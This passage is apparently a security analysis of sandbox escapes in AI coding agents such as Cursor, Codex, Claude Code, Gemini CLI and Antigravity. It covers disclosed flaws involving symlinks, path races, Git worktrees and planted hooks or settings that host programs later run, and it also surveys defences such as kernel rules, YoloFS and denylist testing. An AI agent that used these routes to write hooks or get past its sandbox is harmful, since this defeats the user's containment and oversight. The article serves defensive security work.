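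The Codex flaw has a severity score of 8.6 and the Cursor flaw 9.3, on the same version of the scale. The Codex flaw was rated as requiring some privileges and some action by the user, and the Cursor flaw as requiring neither. The boundary failed in the same way in both products, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which flaw was worse for someone whose agent had read a malicious page.

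CVE-2026-50549 affected Cursor's tool for writing files. Before each write, Cursor resolved the links in the path to confirm that the target was in the workspace. If it couldn't resolve them, it used the original path instead, according to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026). A link in the workspace has a path in the workspace even if it points elsewhere, so the check passed and Cursor wrote to the target without asking for approval. Resolution can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing file, so a fallback is understandable, but a safe one would check the containing folder or refuse the write rather than fail open.

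The security company Cato Networks reported both flaws to Cursor on 19 February 2026 (Ravia, 2026, *DuneSlide*). Cursor rejected the reports four days later, saying that its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers, which was one way to deliver the injected text. This was a poor reason, because web search results could deliver the same text, and the broken check was in Cursor's own code. Cursor's security team reopened the reports after Cato escalated them, and version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws. MITRE's CVE records appeared 12 weeks later, on 25 June, so an operator who relied on them to decide when to update would have had no earlier warning. The records listed no known exploitation at that point.

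Claude Code's flaw involved Git worktrees, which are extra working folders that let a developer have two branches of a project open at once. NVD's *CVE-2026-55607* reports that Claude Code allowed a worktree to be named `.git`, the name Git normally uses for its own data, and let the agent move to worktrees outside the sandbox's area. An attacker could use these two behaviors, along with links and a helper program that Git runs to monitor files, to overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the macOS sandbox.

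| Flaw | Mistaken assumption | Precondition | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-50548, Cursor | A working directory chosen by the agent is a safe place to permit writing | The agent reads injected text during an ordinary task | Version 3.0 |
| CVE-2026-50549, Cursor | If the links in a path can't be resolved, the path itself is a good enough guide | The same, plus a link in the workspace that Cursor can't resolve | Version 3.0 |
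| CVE-2026-55607, Claude Code | A worktree can have any name and location without affecting the boundary | The user clones a malicious repository and runs Claude Code on it | Version 2.1.163 |

The worktree flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 onwards. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) classifies it under path traversal, link following and command injection, which fits an attack that needed several mechanisms, whereas the Cursor flaws needed fewer. Checking the working directory would have been enough to prevent CVE-2026-50548, but a runtime that supports worktrees also has to account for the folders and names that Git treats specially.

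An earlier Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-39861, allowed writes outside the workspace that neither a sandboxed command nor Claude Code could have made alone. According to OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), a sandboxed command could create a link in the workspace that led outside it. The sandbox still stopped the command from writing through the link, but Claude Code's own process ran outside the sandbox. When that process later wrote to a path that passed through the link, it followed the link and changed the outside file without a prompt.

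Version 2.1.64 fixed that flaw but still contained the worktree flaw. OSV lists two scores for CVE-2026-39861, 10.0 under CVSS version 3 and 7.7 under version 4. Only the version 4 score includes a precondition and an action by the user. According to OSV, a reliable attack required getting untrusted content into the model's context.

### The race between checking and using a path

A correct answer can be out of date by the time the runtime acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, or TOCTOU. For example:

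1. The runtime resolves `~/shop/reports/june.txt` and finds that it is in the workspace.
2. Another process replaces the `reports` folder with a link to a folder outside.
3. The runtime opens the path it has just approved, follows the new link and writes to the wrong file.

In an agent session, the other process could be a background command that the agent started earlier. The sandbox lets that command change anything in `~/shop`, including the `reports` folder, so it needs no extra access to win the race.

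Even a careful path check can be out of date by the time the program opens the file. SecureJoin, a function in an open-source library, resolves every link and returns a path that was safe at the time of the check. The library's documentation, in a copy on Lindenii Forge, calls this approach "fundamentally unsafe" if an attacker can change part of the path before the program uses it. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* recommends never using the path again once the file is open. The program should instead use the file descriptor, the kernel's reference to the opened file, which keeps pointing to the same file even if the path changes.

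Since version 1.24, Go has included `os.Root`, which a program can use to keep file access inside one folder. The program opens the folder once as an `os.Root`, then requests files by their names relative to it. Neil explains that `os.Root` follows links that stay inside the folder but blocks links and `..` paths that lead outside it. On most systems, it still refers to the same folder if someone moves it. According to comments in the Go source code, some races remain on Unix when a program changes a file's permissions, owner or timestamps.

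The Node.js file functions lack the calls that `os.Root` relies on, so Neil warns that the race remains there. A runtime built on Node.js would need a helper program or the operating system's sandbox to prevent the race.

Linux can do the check and the opening in one request. The Linux man page *openat2(2)* describes a system call, available since Linux 5.6, that can confine the whole path to a chosen folder. If the path would lead outside, the kernel returns an error. It also returns an error if something changes during the lookup and the kernel can't guarantee that a `..` stayed inside. In that case, the program can try again.

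The option blocks any link that contains a full path from the top of the file system, even if the target is in the workspace. In Ana's project, `images` would work if it pointed to `../assets` but not if it pointed to `/home/ana/shop/assets`. A stricter option blocks all links, which would break many projects.

Neither `os.Root` nor the first of these options stops a path from crossing a mount point, where another folder or disk appears inside the workspace. Neil considers this acceptable because creating a mount point normally requires administrator rights. But in a container, the operator may have mounted a host folder inside the workspace, and a confined path can still reach it. Linux has a separate option that blocks paths from crossing mount points.

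### What TOCTOU-Bench shows

Researchers have studied these races in agents, but mostly outside the file system. Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey concern them. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines what happens if a web page changes after a browser agent has chosen a button but before it clicks. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench.

The benchmark contains 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated environments for banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each task needs at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong labelled a task as vulnerable if an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. By that standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o as the main model:

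- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences of calls reduced the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, and only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Joining two tool calls into one cut the average time between them in the Slack environment from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

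With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the time between calls fell by 95%. If the percentages are of all 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight tasks to five, too few to say much about how well the defences would work elsewhere. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12% of the executed runs were vulnerable when the agent had made vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks.

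The benchmark counts runs in which a change could have caused harm, not attacks that got past a path check, so it doesn't test a file sandbox. Its gaps between check and use last seconds because the model must read one result before it makes the next call. The gap between a runtime's path check and its use of the path is usually far shorter, but an attacker's program can keep trying. Shortening that gap is a weak defence when opening the file through the kernel can remove it.

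The benchmark is more relevant to files that change between an agent's check and its use of them, which sandboxes don't prevent. Suppose an agent reads the shop's price list, finds no errors and then imports it with a second tool call. If another process edits the list in between, the agent publishes prices it never checked. The sandbox allows this because every access is inside the workspace. Rashidi attributes both these races and the lingering permissions that PORTICO withdraws to systems that check something once and then trust it indefinitely.

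### Runtime checks, mounts and kernel rules

A path check inside the runtime doesn't cover files that a test script opens directly. Shell commands therefore need limits that the kernel enforces. On Linux, the main ways to restrict file access are mounts and Landlock rules.

If the runtime uses bubblewrap and doesn't mount `/home/ana/pictures`, the link `shared` has no target inside the sandbox, and an attacker can't get around this by replacing a folder with a link at the last moment. Bubblewrap can also mount `~/shop` as writable and then mount `~/shop/.git` over it as read-only, so the read-only rule is enforced in the same way as the outer boundary. A runtime that only confines paths to `~/shop` still has to ensure that the path can't change between its check for `.git` and the write.

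*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a program creates a Landlock rule by opening a folder and giving the kernel the resulting reference, so the rule applies to the folder itself rather than to a path string. A rule for `~/shop` also covers `~/shop/.git`. Within one set of rules, an access is allowed if any rule permits it, so no other rule can take that permission away.

According to the Codex documentation in git.halfakop.ru's *linux-sandbox*, Codex keeps using bubblewrap for policies with read-only or blocked areas inside a writable folder if the older policy format can't express them. It falls back to Landlock only for policies that mean the same thing in the older format.

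Landlock is stronger when sandboxes are nested. Each new set of rules adds a layer, and a process can open a file only if every layer permits it. The intersection rule for child agents works the same way.

Landlock also has gaps. Its file restrictions don't apply to files that a process opened before the rules took effect, so a runtime should close any that a command shouldn't be able to use. Older kernels also support fewer restrictions. For example, the first two versions of Landlock can't stop a command from emptying a file it has no permission to write to. Salaün recommends that programs enforce whatever the kernel supports, which is sensible for software that must run on many machines but can leave an operator with less protection than expected. Salaün also lists a kernel bug, since fixed, that could widen access when a process moved a folder out of a mounted area.

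Either mechanism is much safer for shell commands than a path check in the runtime. But kernel enforcement would not have prevented the working directory flaws in Codex and Cursor, because both runtimes configured the sandbox to allow writes to the wrong folder. Kernel enforcement would probably have stopped CVE-2026-50549 and CVE-2026-39861 if the runtimes had also sandboxed their own file tools.

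If Ana runs the whole runtime in a container or virtual machine and mounts only `~/shop`, a mistaken writable root can't expose the rest of her home folder.

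## Files that the agent writes and the host later trusts

Mounting only `~/shop` limits where an agent can write, but Ana's own programs read that folder too. Suppose an agent adds an automatic task to her code editor's settings for the project. The sandbox permits the write because the file is in the workspace. When Ana next opens the project, the editor runs the agent's task on the host, outside the sandbox, with her full permissions.

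*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a study by the company Pillar Security, divides the sandbox boundary into three layers: the commands an agent can run, the files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A sandbox policy usually covers only the first two. The third matters because development tools act on project files automatically. A Python extension looks for interpreters, a Git extension scans the repository, and a runtime runs hooks when a session starts or a turn ends. The developers of these features could assume that a person had written the project's configuration. A trust prompt doesn't help much, because the user trusted the folder before the agent changed it.

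### Which files need protection

| Kind of file | Example | What reads it on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime settings | `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | The agent runtime, when it starts |
| Hooks | Commands listed in those settings, and the scripts they call | The runtime, at set events |
| Standing instructions | `AGENTS.md` | The runtime, which passes them to the model in later sessions |
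| Editor tasks | Files in `.vscode` | The code editor |
| Git metadata | Git's own hooks and configuration, normally in `.git` | Git, and the editor's Git extension |
| Project interpreters | The copy of Python in a project's virtual environment | The editor's Python extension |
| Programs named after system tools | A program in the project folder, on Windows | Any program that searches the current folder first |

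The last row comes from a flaw in Gemini CLI. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of the security company Cymulate, reports that the Windows version looked in the project folder for a program it needed to start its sandbox. If the folder contained a program with the right name, Gemini CLI ran it on the host before the container existed.

Ana could look for such changes when she reviews the agent's work, but an ordinary Git comparison leaves many of them out. It doesn't include the contents of `.git`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Git also misses files outside the repository and files that the project tells it to ignore. The ignored files often include developers' personal settings and virtual environments. Ana's review may therefore miss a planted hook or a changed interpreter.

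### A settings file that did not exist yet

CVE-2026-25725 affected Claude Code's Linux sandbox in versions before 2.1.2. Claude Code made `.claude/settings.json` read-only for sandboxed commands, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. According to OSV, its parent folder was writable, so malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook. When the user restarted Claude Code, the hook ran with the user's permissions on the host.

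The file was normally missing. Kalendarov and colleagues, who found the flaw, explain that it doesn't exist until someone configures settings for the project, so developers who had never done this were exposed. Creating a harmless settings file before starting the sandbox triggered the protection, which gave users a workaround until they could update.

Cymulate reported the flaw on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic released a fix 16 days later. The public record was published on 6 February, with a severity score of 7.7. Updating prevents sandboxed code from planting a new hook in this way but doesn't delete one already planted, so anyone who used an affected version on untrusted material should also check their projects' settings files for hooks they don't recognise.

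### What a complete rule covers

Claude Code now protects missing settings files with the read-only placeholders described earlier. That closes the gap for the paths on its list, but a complete rule has to cover more than a list of paths:

- the protected path, whether or not a file exists there;
- the folders above it, so that a command can't move a protected folder aside and create another with the same name;
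- every tool that can write, including built-in file editors, MCP servers and child agents;
- every name and location from which a host program will accept the file;
- any script or program that the protected file tells the host to run.

Codex is an example of why the third item matters. Kalendarov and colleagues found that when a project had no `.codex` settings folder, Codex's file-editing tool could create one without asking the user. A read-only rule that applied only to shell commands would not have stopped this.

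Cursor's Git flaws illustrate the fourth. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records a sandbox escape through Git hooks in February. Cursor 2.5 fixed it by blocking sandboxed writes to the configuration files in `.git`, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26268*. But Git can keep its data in a folder with another name, and Pillar found that Cursor's path rules missed this case. The editor's Git extension then read the agent's configuration and ran a program named in it. Version 3.0.0 fixed this second flaw. A complete rule would protect any folder that Git accepts as a repository, not just `.git`, the folder most projects use.

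An operator can add a harmless check to the acceptance test by having the agent try to create a blank file at each protected path in an empty test project, first with a shell command and then with its built-in file tool. Every attempt should fail. A test in a project that already has these files would have missed CVE-2026-25725.

### Seven findings in four products

Pillar published its study on 20 July 2026, after several months of work on Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. The table shows the responses Pillar reported at the time.

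| Product | What the host trusted | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | Git metadata in a folder not called `.git` | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE pending |
| Cursor | Hooks in a Claude Code settings file | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
| Antigravity | An editor task that the agent had written | Accepted as valid but downgraded as hard to exploit |
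| Antigravity | Operating-system features that its macOS rules forgot to block | Accepted as valid but downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Codex CLI | A Git command judged safe by its name | Fixed in 0.95.0, bounty paid, CVE pending |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Requests to Docker's control interface | Fixed, with one advisory listed |

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. This describes the Antigravity task and the three findings that affected only Cursor well, but the other three findings have less to do with files. All seven are better described as cases where something outside the sandbox did work for the agent without being bound by the agent's restrictions. Protecting every file in the earlier table would therefore have prevented about half of these escapes.

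Pillar gives version numbers for only some of the fixes. Users need at least Cursor 3.0.0 and Codex 0.95.0 to get those. Cursor 3.0 also fixes the working directory and link flaws that Cato Networks reported.

The Docker finding is less certain because Pillar lists one advisory for three products. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products and that Google left its two Antigravity findings unpatched. Only three companies make the four products, so that count is right only if Google fixed Gemini CLI. Users of Gemini CLI can check Google's release notes for a fix instead of relying on either summary.

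### How Cursor came to run Claude Code's hooks

Cursor could read hooks from Claude Code's settings files, so that teams using both products could configure their automation once. One of these files, `.claude/settings.local.json`, is in the workspace, where a malicious project could supply it or an agent could create it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor could run the commands in this file without the user's specific approval.

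The approval step failed because Cursor applied its sandbox and approval rules to commands that the agent ran directly, while its hook engine ran commands from the file by a separate route. When the agent's turn ended, the hook ran on the host with the user's permissions. It could read local data or run again after later turns. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen (2026) confirmed the escape in version 2.4.37 with a hook that opened the Calculator app.

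Even before the fix for CVE-2026-25725, Claude Code's own sandbox made `settings.local.json` read-only and left only the file next to it unprotected. Cursor had adopted the file's format but not this protection. The same problem can arise without any compatibility feature if a developer uses two agents on one project, because an agent in one product may be able to write settings that the other product runs. Each sandbox therefore has to protect the other product's files as well as its own.

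The flaw has a severity score of 8.5, and version 3.0.0 fixed it. Cohen describes two possible fixes. The weaker one is to ask for approval before running a hook from the workspace, showing the user both the command and the file it came from. The stronger one is to run hooks under the same sandbox and approval rules as the agent's other commands, so the user doesn't have to judge whether an unfamiliar command is safe.

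### Whether later readers belong to the boundary

Vendors have given several reasons for not treating reports like these as serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI's reply to Cymulate is the most disputed. Codex could create the missing `.codex` folder and, at the next start, load a notification command from the new settings file. It ran that command outside the sandbox, even with the sandbox on. The new file could also switch the sandbox off for later sessions.

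Cymulate reported this to OpenAI on 16 February 2026. Eight days later, OpenAI closed the report as "informational", a label for reports that don't call for a fix. OpenAI said that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the settings file required the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that no approval prompt appeared when the folder was missing, and that prompt injection was only one way to deliver the attack. They received no substantive answer and still listed the problem as unfixed on 7 April.

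OpenAI's second reason would be good if the prompt always appeared, but Cymulate demonstrated a case in which it didn't, and OpenAI's reply, as Cymulate reports it, doesn't address that case. The first reason is weaker, because a sandbox should limit a command regardless of what led the model to request it, and a vendor can protect a settings folder without solving prompt injection.

Google, by contrast, accepted both Antigravity findings as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their priority, because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. This judgement about likelihood seems too optimistic for a coding agent, since developers routinely open other people's repositories. Google received Cymulate's Gemini CLI reports in January and gave no decision on them within 90 days.

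A vendor can also argue that the behaviour is documented. Anthropic documents that hooks run with the user's full access, so a hook the user wrote is working as intended when it runs outside the sandbox. But it doesn't document that a sandboxed command may write the hook, so Anthropic could treat CVE-2026-25725 as a vulnerability without changing how hooks work.

Cohen and colleagues at Pillar take the opposite view to an extreme, writing that an agent which can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". Taken literally, this would apply to every coding agent, because source code is a future input to a compiler. If Ana runs the agent's new program on the host, it has her permissions, and protecting settings files can't prevent that. Pillar and Cymulate benefit from a broad definition of the problem because they sell products meant to detect or test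 for these attacks, while agent vendors benefit from a narrow one.

It is more useful to ask whether the host program acts automatically, and whether the same vendor controls it:

| What happens after the agent writes the file | Who should prevent the escape |
|---|---|
| The runtime loads it as its own settings or hooks | The runtime's vendor |
| An editor with a built-in agent runs it automatically | The editor's vendor |
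| A separate editor or Git program runs it automatically | The operator, with help from both vendors |
| Ana reads a script and decides to run it | Ana |

By this standard, the Codex report, the Cursor hooks and the Antigravity task all count as vulnerabilities, because in each case one vendor supplied both the agent and the program that trusted the agent's file. No vendor is clearly responsible for the case in the third row. A runtime's vendor can't know every tool on a developer's computer, and an editor's vendor can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a task unless something records who wrote it.

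### What counted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own's rules offer another definition of a sandbox escape, because judges have to decide quickly whether an entry counts. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, tested coding agents in their default configuration, with any default sandbox switched on. An entry had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a repository or web page, during a common use of the agent. It then had to run code and act outside the product's intended sandbox and permission boundaries.

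These rules partly support the researchers, because entries are judged by their effect outside the sandbox and can involve flaws in the "native tooling" an agent relies on, although the organisers decide which tools qualify. The rules also partly support the vendors, because they exclude third-party extensions and the exploitation of intended functionality. They don't make clear whether a hook planted by an agent would qualify, since running hooks is intended but letting an agent add one probably isn't.

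The contest's general rules don't allow an entry that writes a malicious file to the Startup folder and waits for the next login. The coding-agent category permits several interactions with the user, but the organisers decide which ones, so it is unclear whether an escape that depends on restarting the agent, as CVE-2026-25725 did, would have counted.

Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reports the first day's results, and his second and third posts cover the rest. Across the three days, the category had 11 attempts:

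| Target | New vulnerability | Vulnerability already known | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three attacks on Claude Code worked on stage, but the judges classed them as collisions, meaning that someone had already reported or demonstrated the flaw. Nobody won with a new vulnerability in Claude Code, but that doesn't show it is the safest product, because a vendor can know about a vulnerability and still be shipping it. It is also hard to tell which product is safest from 11 attempts, since contestants chose their targets and the order of the attempts was random.

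The contest also gives limited evidence about agent-written files, because most technical details are still confidential. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) attributes the flaws in all three coding agents to similar causes: developer tools with powerful features that have become liabilities, and prompts that ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge. Trend Micro sponsored the contest, and the article's author took part in some of the disclosures.

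CODE BLUE's *Agent2Shell* (2026), a conference talk abstract about a $20,000 contest entry, describes attacks on Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI in which configuration in the workspace runs code before the product's protections take effect. The configuration file comes with the repository, so the agent doesn't have to write it. The host makes the same mistake of trusting the file, and a fix that makes the host treat workspace configuration as untrusted would cover both cases.

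The organisers have kept the same main exclusions for Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*. Rashidi interprets the Berlin rules as distinguishing between manipulating a model and crossing an execution boundary. That distinction weakens OpenAI's first reason for closing the Codex report, because although prompt injection alone earns nothing under the contest's rules, an entry can begin with it if code then runs outside the sandbox.

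### Protecting settings without blocking work

The simplest fix is to make these files read-only, which the kernel can enforce. But some of them change during ordinary work. An agent can't commit to Git if `.git` is read-only, as it is in the shop policy, and installing a Python package can change the virtual environment that contains the project's interpreter. Ana can make the commits herself and give the agent a separate virtual environment that her editor never uses. Both arrangements are less convenient for her, but they are easier to maintain than a long list of exceptions.

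Another option is to keep the settings outside the workspace. A repository then can't supply them, and a command confined to the workspace can't change them. The team can no longer share settings through Git, but an organisation can distribute them in other ways, such as managed settings.

The agent must also have no access to the new location. Gemini CLI kept its user settings in `.gemini` in the home folder, but Kalendarov and colleagues found that it mounted the `.gemini` folder in the sandbox container with write access. A hook planted there would run on the host the next time the user started Gemini CLI in any project, whereas a hook in a project's settings affects only that project. The folder also held the user's Google login token, which malicious code could read without waiting for a restart. Google had not released a fix by 7 April 2026, according to Cymulate.

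A runtime could also store a fingerprint of each approved hook and block any changed version until the user approves it. Many hooks call a script, so the fingerprint has to include the script's contents. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite the script without changing the approved line in the settings.

Too many of these prompts would bring back approval fatigue. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. A runtime with that record could prompt only for hooks that came from an agent or a repository. The record would have to be stored outside the workspace, or the agent could change it too.

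Sandboxing the programs that read the files, as Cohen proposes for hooks, makes it less important to recognise every dangerous file. Some hooks, such as a desktop notification or a signing tool, may need access to the host, so the runtime could sandbox hooks by default and let the user exempt particular commands. The runtime still couldn't control a separate editor, so Ana would have to run the editor's extensions in a container too, or switch off their automatic features.

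### Holding back writes until the user reviews them

Zhong and colleagues reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, across 13 agent runtimes. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. About 42% of the harmful or demonstrated cases affected something outside the project, and some involved agents changing an editor's security settings. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases caused losses that the user couldn't fully recover.

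These percentages describe what people chose to report, so they don't measure how often an agent causes harm. The product counts don't measure this either, because popular products attract more reports. Claude Code had the most (97). The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then used an agent to label the whole set and reviewed its output.

Their response is YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them:

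1. The agent runs a command and sees what looks like the normal file system.
2. YoloFS stores any changed files separately and leaves the originals alone.
3. After the command, the agent gets a list of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't do either.

The second step matters most for files that the host later trusts. If an agent adds a hook or an editor task, it doesn't reach programs outside YoloFS until the user commits the changes. The review also covers files outside the project. In the paper's example, it lists a new entry in the file that controls who can log in over SSH, and a replaced shell startup file. Reading a secret can't be undone this way, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads from a sensitive location.

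Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 detected and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, it accepted the changes, but they remained uncommitted, so a user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks.

The model missed three cases, including the only two tasks in which just configuration files changed. In one of those two, a setup script replaced the project's settings, and the model judged the new contents "safe and expected". Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an agent can't be relied on to spot a dangerous settings change. None of the 11 tasks planted something for a host program to run later, so YoloFS's protection against that is inferred from its design and was not tested directly.

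The extra review did not slow routine work much. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Codex without YoloFS succeeded on every task, also with an average of 0.4 interruptions. These counts cover permission requests during a task, not the time a user would spend reviewing changes at the end.

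YoloFS supports only Linux kernel versions 6.8 and 7.0, so it doesn't run on macOS or Windows. If Ana previews the shop in a program outside YoloFS, she won't see the agent's edits until she commits them, and committing early gives up part of the protection. A user who commits a long list of changes without reading it will also release any planted hook it contains. A review screen could reduce that risk by putting the files that host programs run automatically at the top of the list.

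## Command rules and tools that run outside the sandbox

Reviewing the agent's changes doesn't protect files it shouldn't read. Suppose Ana wants to keep Claude Code from reading `~/shop/.env`, a file in her project that contains the shop's database password. Adding the file to the sandbox's list of unreadable files isn't enough, because that list applies only to sandboxed shell commands.

A permission rule that denies reading the file works better, because it stops both the built-in Read tool and sandboxed commands. In its guide to Claude Code, the University of Vermont recommends such rules for paths that Claude should never access, because users can't override a rule that an administrator has put in managed settings. But these rules don't control which files an MCP server or an excluded command opens once it is running.

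### What limits each tool

The table shows where each type of tool runs in Claude Code and Codex, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, and which component limits it.

| Tool type | Claude Code: where it runs | Claude Code: what limits it | Codex: where it runs | Codex: what limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | In the sandbox, if it is on | Permission rules, then the kernel | In the sandbox | The kernel, with approval for anything beyond the sandbox |
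| Built-in file tools | On the host, in Claude Code's own process | Permission rules | Within the sandbox's limits | The sandbox mode, with approval for edits outside the workspace |
| Web tools | Outside the sandbox | Permission rules | Separately from shell commands | A web search setting |
| MCP servers and connected apps | Local servers run on the host with the user's full access | Permission rules, which control calls to the server | In the server or app | Approval for calls that declare side effects |
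| Approved exceptions | On the host | The user, a rule or a second model | Outside the sandbox | The user, a rule or a reviewer agent |

In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of permitted servers doesn't apply to the WebFetch tool. In Codex, the model can search the web even when its shell commands have no network access. By default, these searches use an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it.

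A permission rule can stop the model from calling an MCP server's tool, but it can't limit what the server does after a permitted call. Codex always asks before calling a tool labelled as destructive, even if the tool is also labelled as read-only, which is the safer way to resolve the contradiction. However, the tool's author supplies the labels, so Codex may not ask if one is missing. Ana should therefore check a local MCP server as carefully as any other program she installs.

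Claude Code can also open applications and control the screen. It does this on the user's real desktop, with a permission prompt for each application.

### Why a command's name is not enough

The name at the start of a command identifies a program, but the program's effects depend on several other things:

- its options, which can make a command that normally displays information write a file instead;
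- variables set in front of the command, which can change which program runs;
- the files it reads, such as the list of build steps that `make` follows;
- the folder it starts in, which can determine which of those files it finds.

In Claude Code's mode that automatically approves sandboxed commands, `npm test` runs without a prompt, but `FOO=bar npm test` goes through the ordinary permission check because it starts with a variable assignment. Both commands run in the sandbox, which limits the harm if the check wrongly allows a command.

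Codex's safe-command list included a Git command that normally only displays information. According to Cohen and colleagues, Codex approved the command by name without accounting for its arguments or Git's side effects. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0. The general fix is to evaluate the whole command, including its options. OpenAI's documentation now says that under the `untrusted` approval policy, which automatically runs only known-safe reading commands, Git options that redirect output or override configuration need approval.

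The runtime also has to check the model's text before a built-in tool passes it to another program, because that text can change what the program does. This applies even to tools that seem only to read, such as search. In February 2026, Google fixed a flaw in Antigravity's built-in search tool.

### Allowlists and denylists of commands

Allowlists and denylists can each have missing entries or entries that are too broad, but these mistakes have opposite effects:

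| Mistake | Effect in an allowlist | Effect in a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is missing | A harmless command needs approval or fails | A harmful command runs |
| An entry is too broad | A harmful command runs | A harmless command fails |

A denylist is hard to complete because a computer has far more programs than most people know. An allowlist is usually safer, since if a harmless command is missing, Ana will notice when it fails and can add it. But the Codex flaw came from an allowlist entry that covered too much.

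Strict command matching can be safe in an allowlist but unsafe in a denylist. Claude Code's list of excluded commands is an allowlist for running outside the sandbox. An entry for `docker` commands doesn't match the program's full path or a script that calls Docker, so those stay in the sandbox. If Claude chains several commands together, the whole chain stays in the sandbox unless every command matches. But if a deny rule fails to match an unusual form of a command, the rule doesn't block it.

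Antigravity's macOS sandbox shows the same problem at the operating-system level. Its Seatbelt profile permitted everything by default and listed the operations to block. Cohen and colleagues found operating-system features missing from the list that let code run outside the sandbox. To keep such a profile safe, its developers have to consider every macOS feature, including new ones. A profile that blocks everything by default will break some programs until its developers list what those programs need, but a broken program is much easier to notice than a gap in the sandbox.

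### How often denylists miss a command

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 command denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, chosen at random from 24,453 repositories, 573 were for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 136 were for Codex. About 95% of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars.

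They considered seven things a command can do to a file: read, write, create, delete or copy it, or change its permissions or owner. If a list stops at least one command from deleting a file, they count it as trying to block deletion. The list is fragile for deletion if another command on the test machine can delete the same file and no rule stops it. For each operation, they calculated

fragility rate = lists that block the operation incompletely ÷ lists that block it at all.

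Their program, ShellSieve, finds the missing commands in several steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a command's documentation and proposes ways in which it could perform one of the seven operations.
2. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox on test files.
3. It checks whether the operation took place, for example whether a file has gone.
4. If the attempt failed, the model can correct it up to five times.
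5. ShellSieve compares the confirmed commands with each denylist.

The rate ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across operations. Each rate excludes lists that don't address that operation, so the denominators differ. Popular projects had lower rates for four of the seven operations, but no group of projects had a rate below 44.4% for any of them.

The third step makes the individual findings reliable, because every command that ShellSieve reports has performed the operation in a test. The model probably overlooked some commands, so Chen and Lin treat the rates as a lower bound. They tested only the programs in a standard Debian Linux image. They also left out network operations, so the results don't show how well denylists prevent an agent from sending data away.

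The weakest part of the method is how it infers what a list's author wanted. Someone who denies one deletion command may want to prevent a common accident, not stop every possible deletion. Chen and Lin suggest that people deliberately leave some versatile commands off their lists because the agent needs them for other work. The method may therefore count a list as fragile even if it blocks everything its author meant to block.

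Their evidence for that explanation is limited. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. But a command that can do more has more chances to get past a list, so some of that gap would appear even if nobody left those commands out deliberately. Less popular commands were also more likely to be missing for every operation except deletion, which fits the simpler explanation that the people writing the lists hadn't heard of them.

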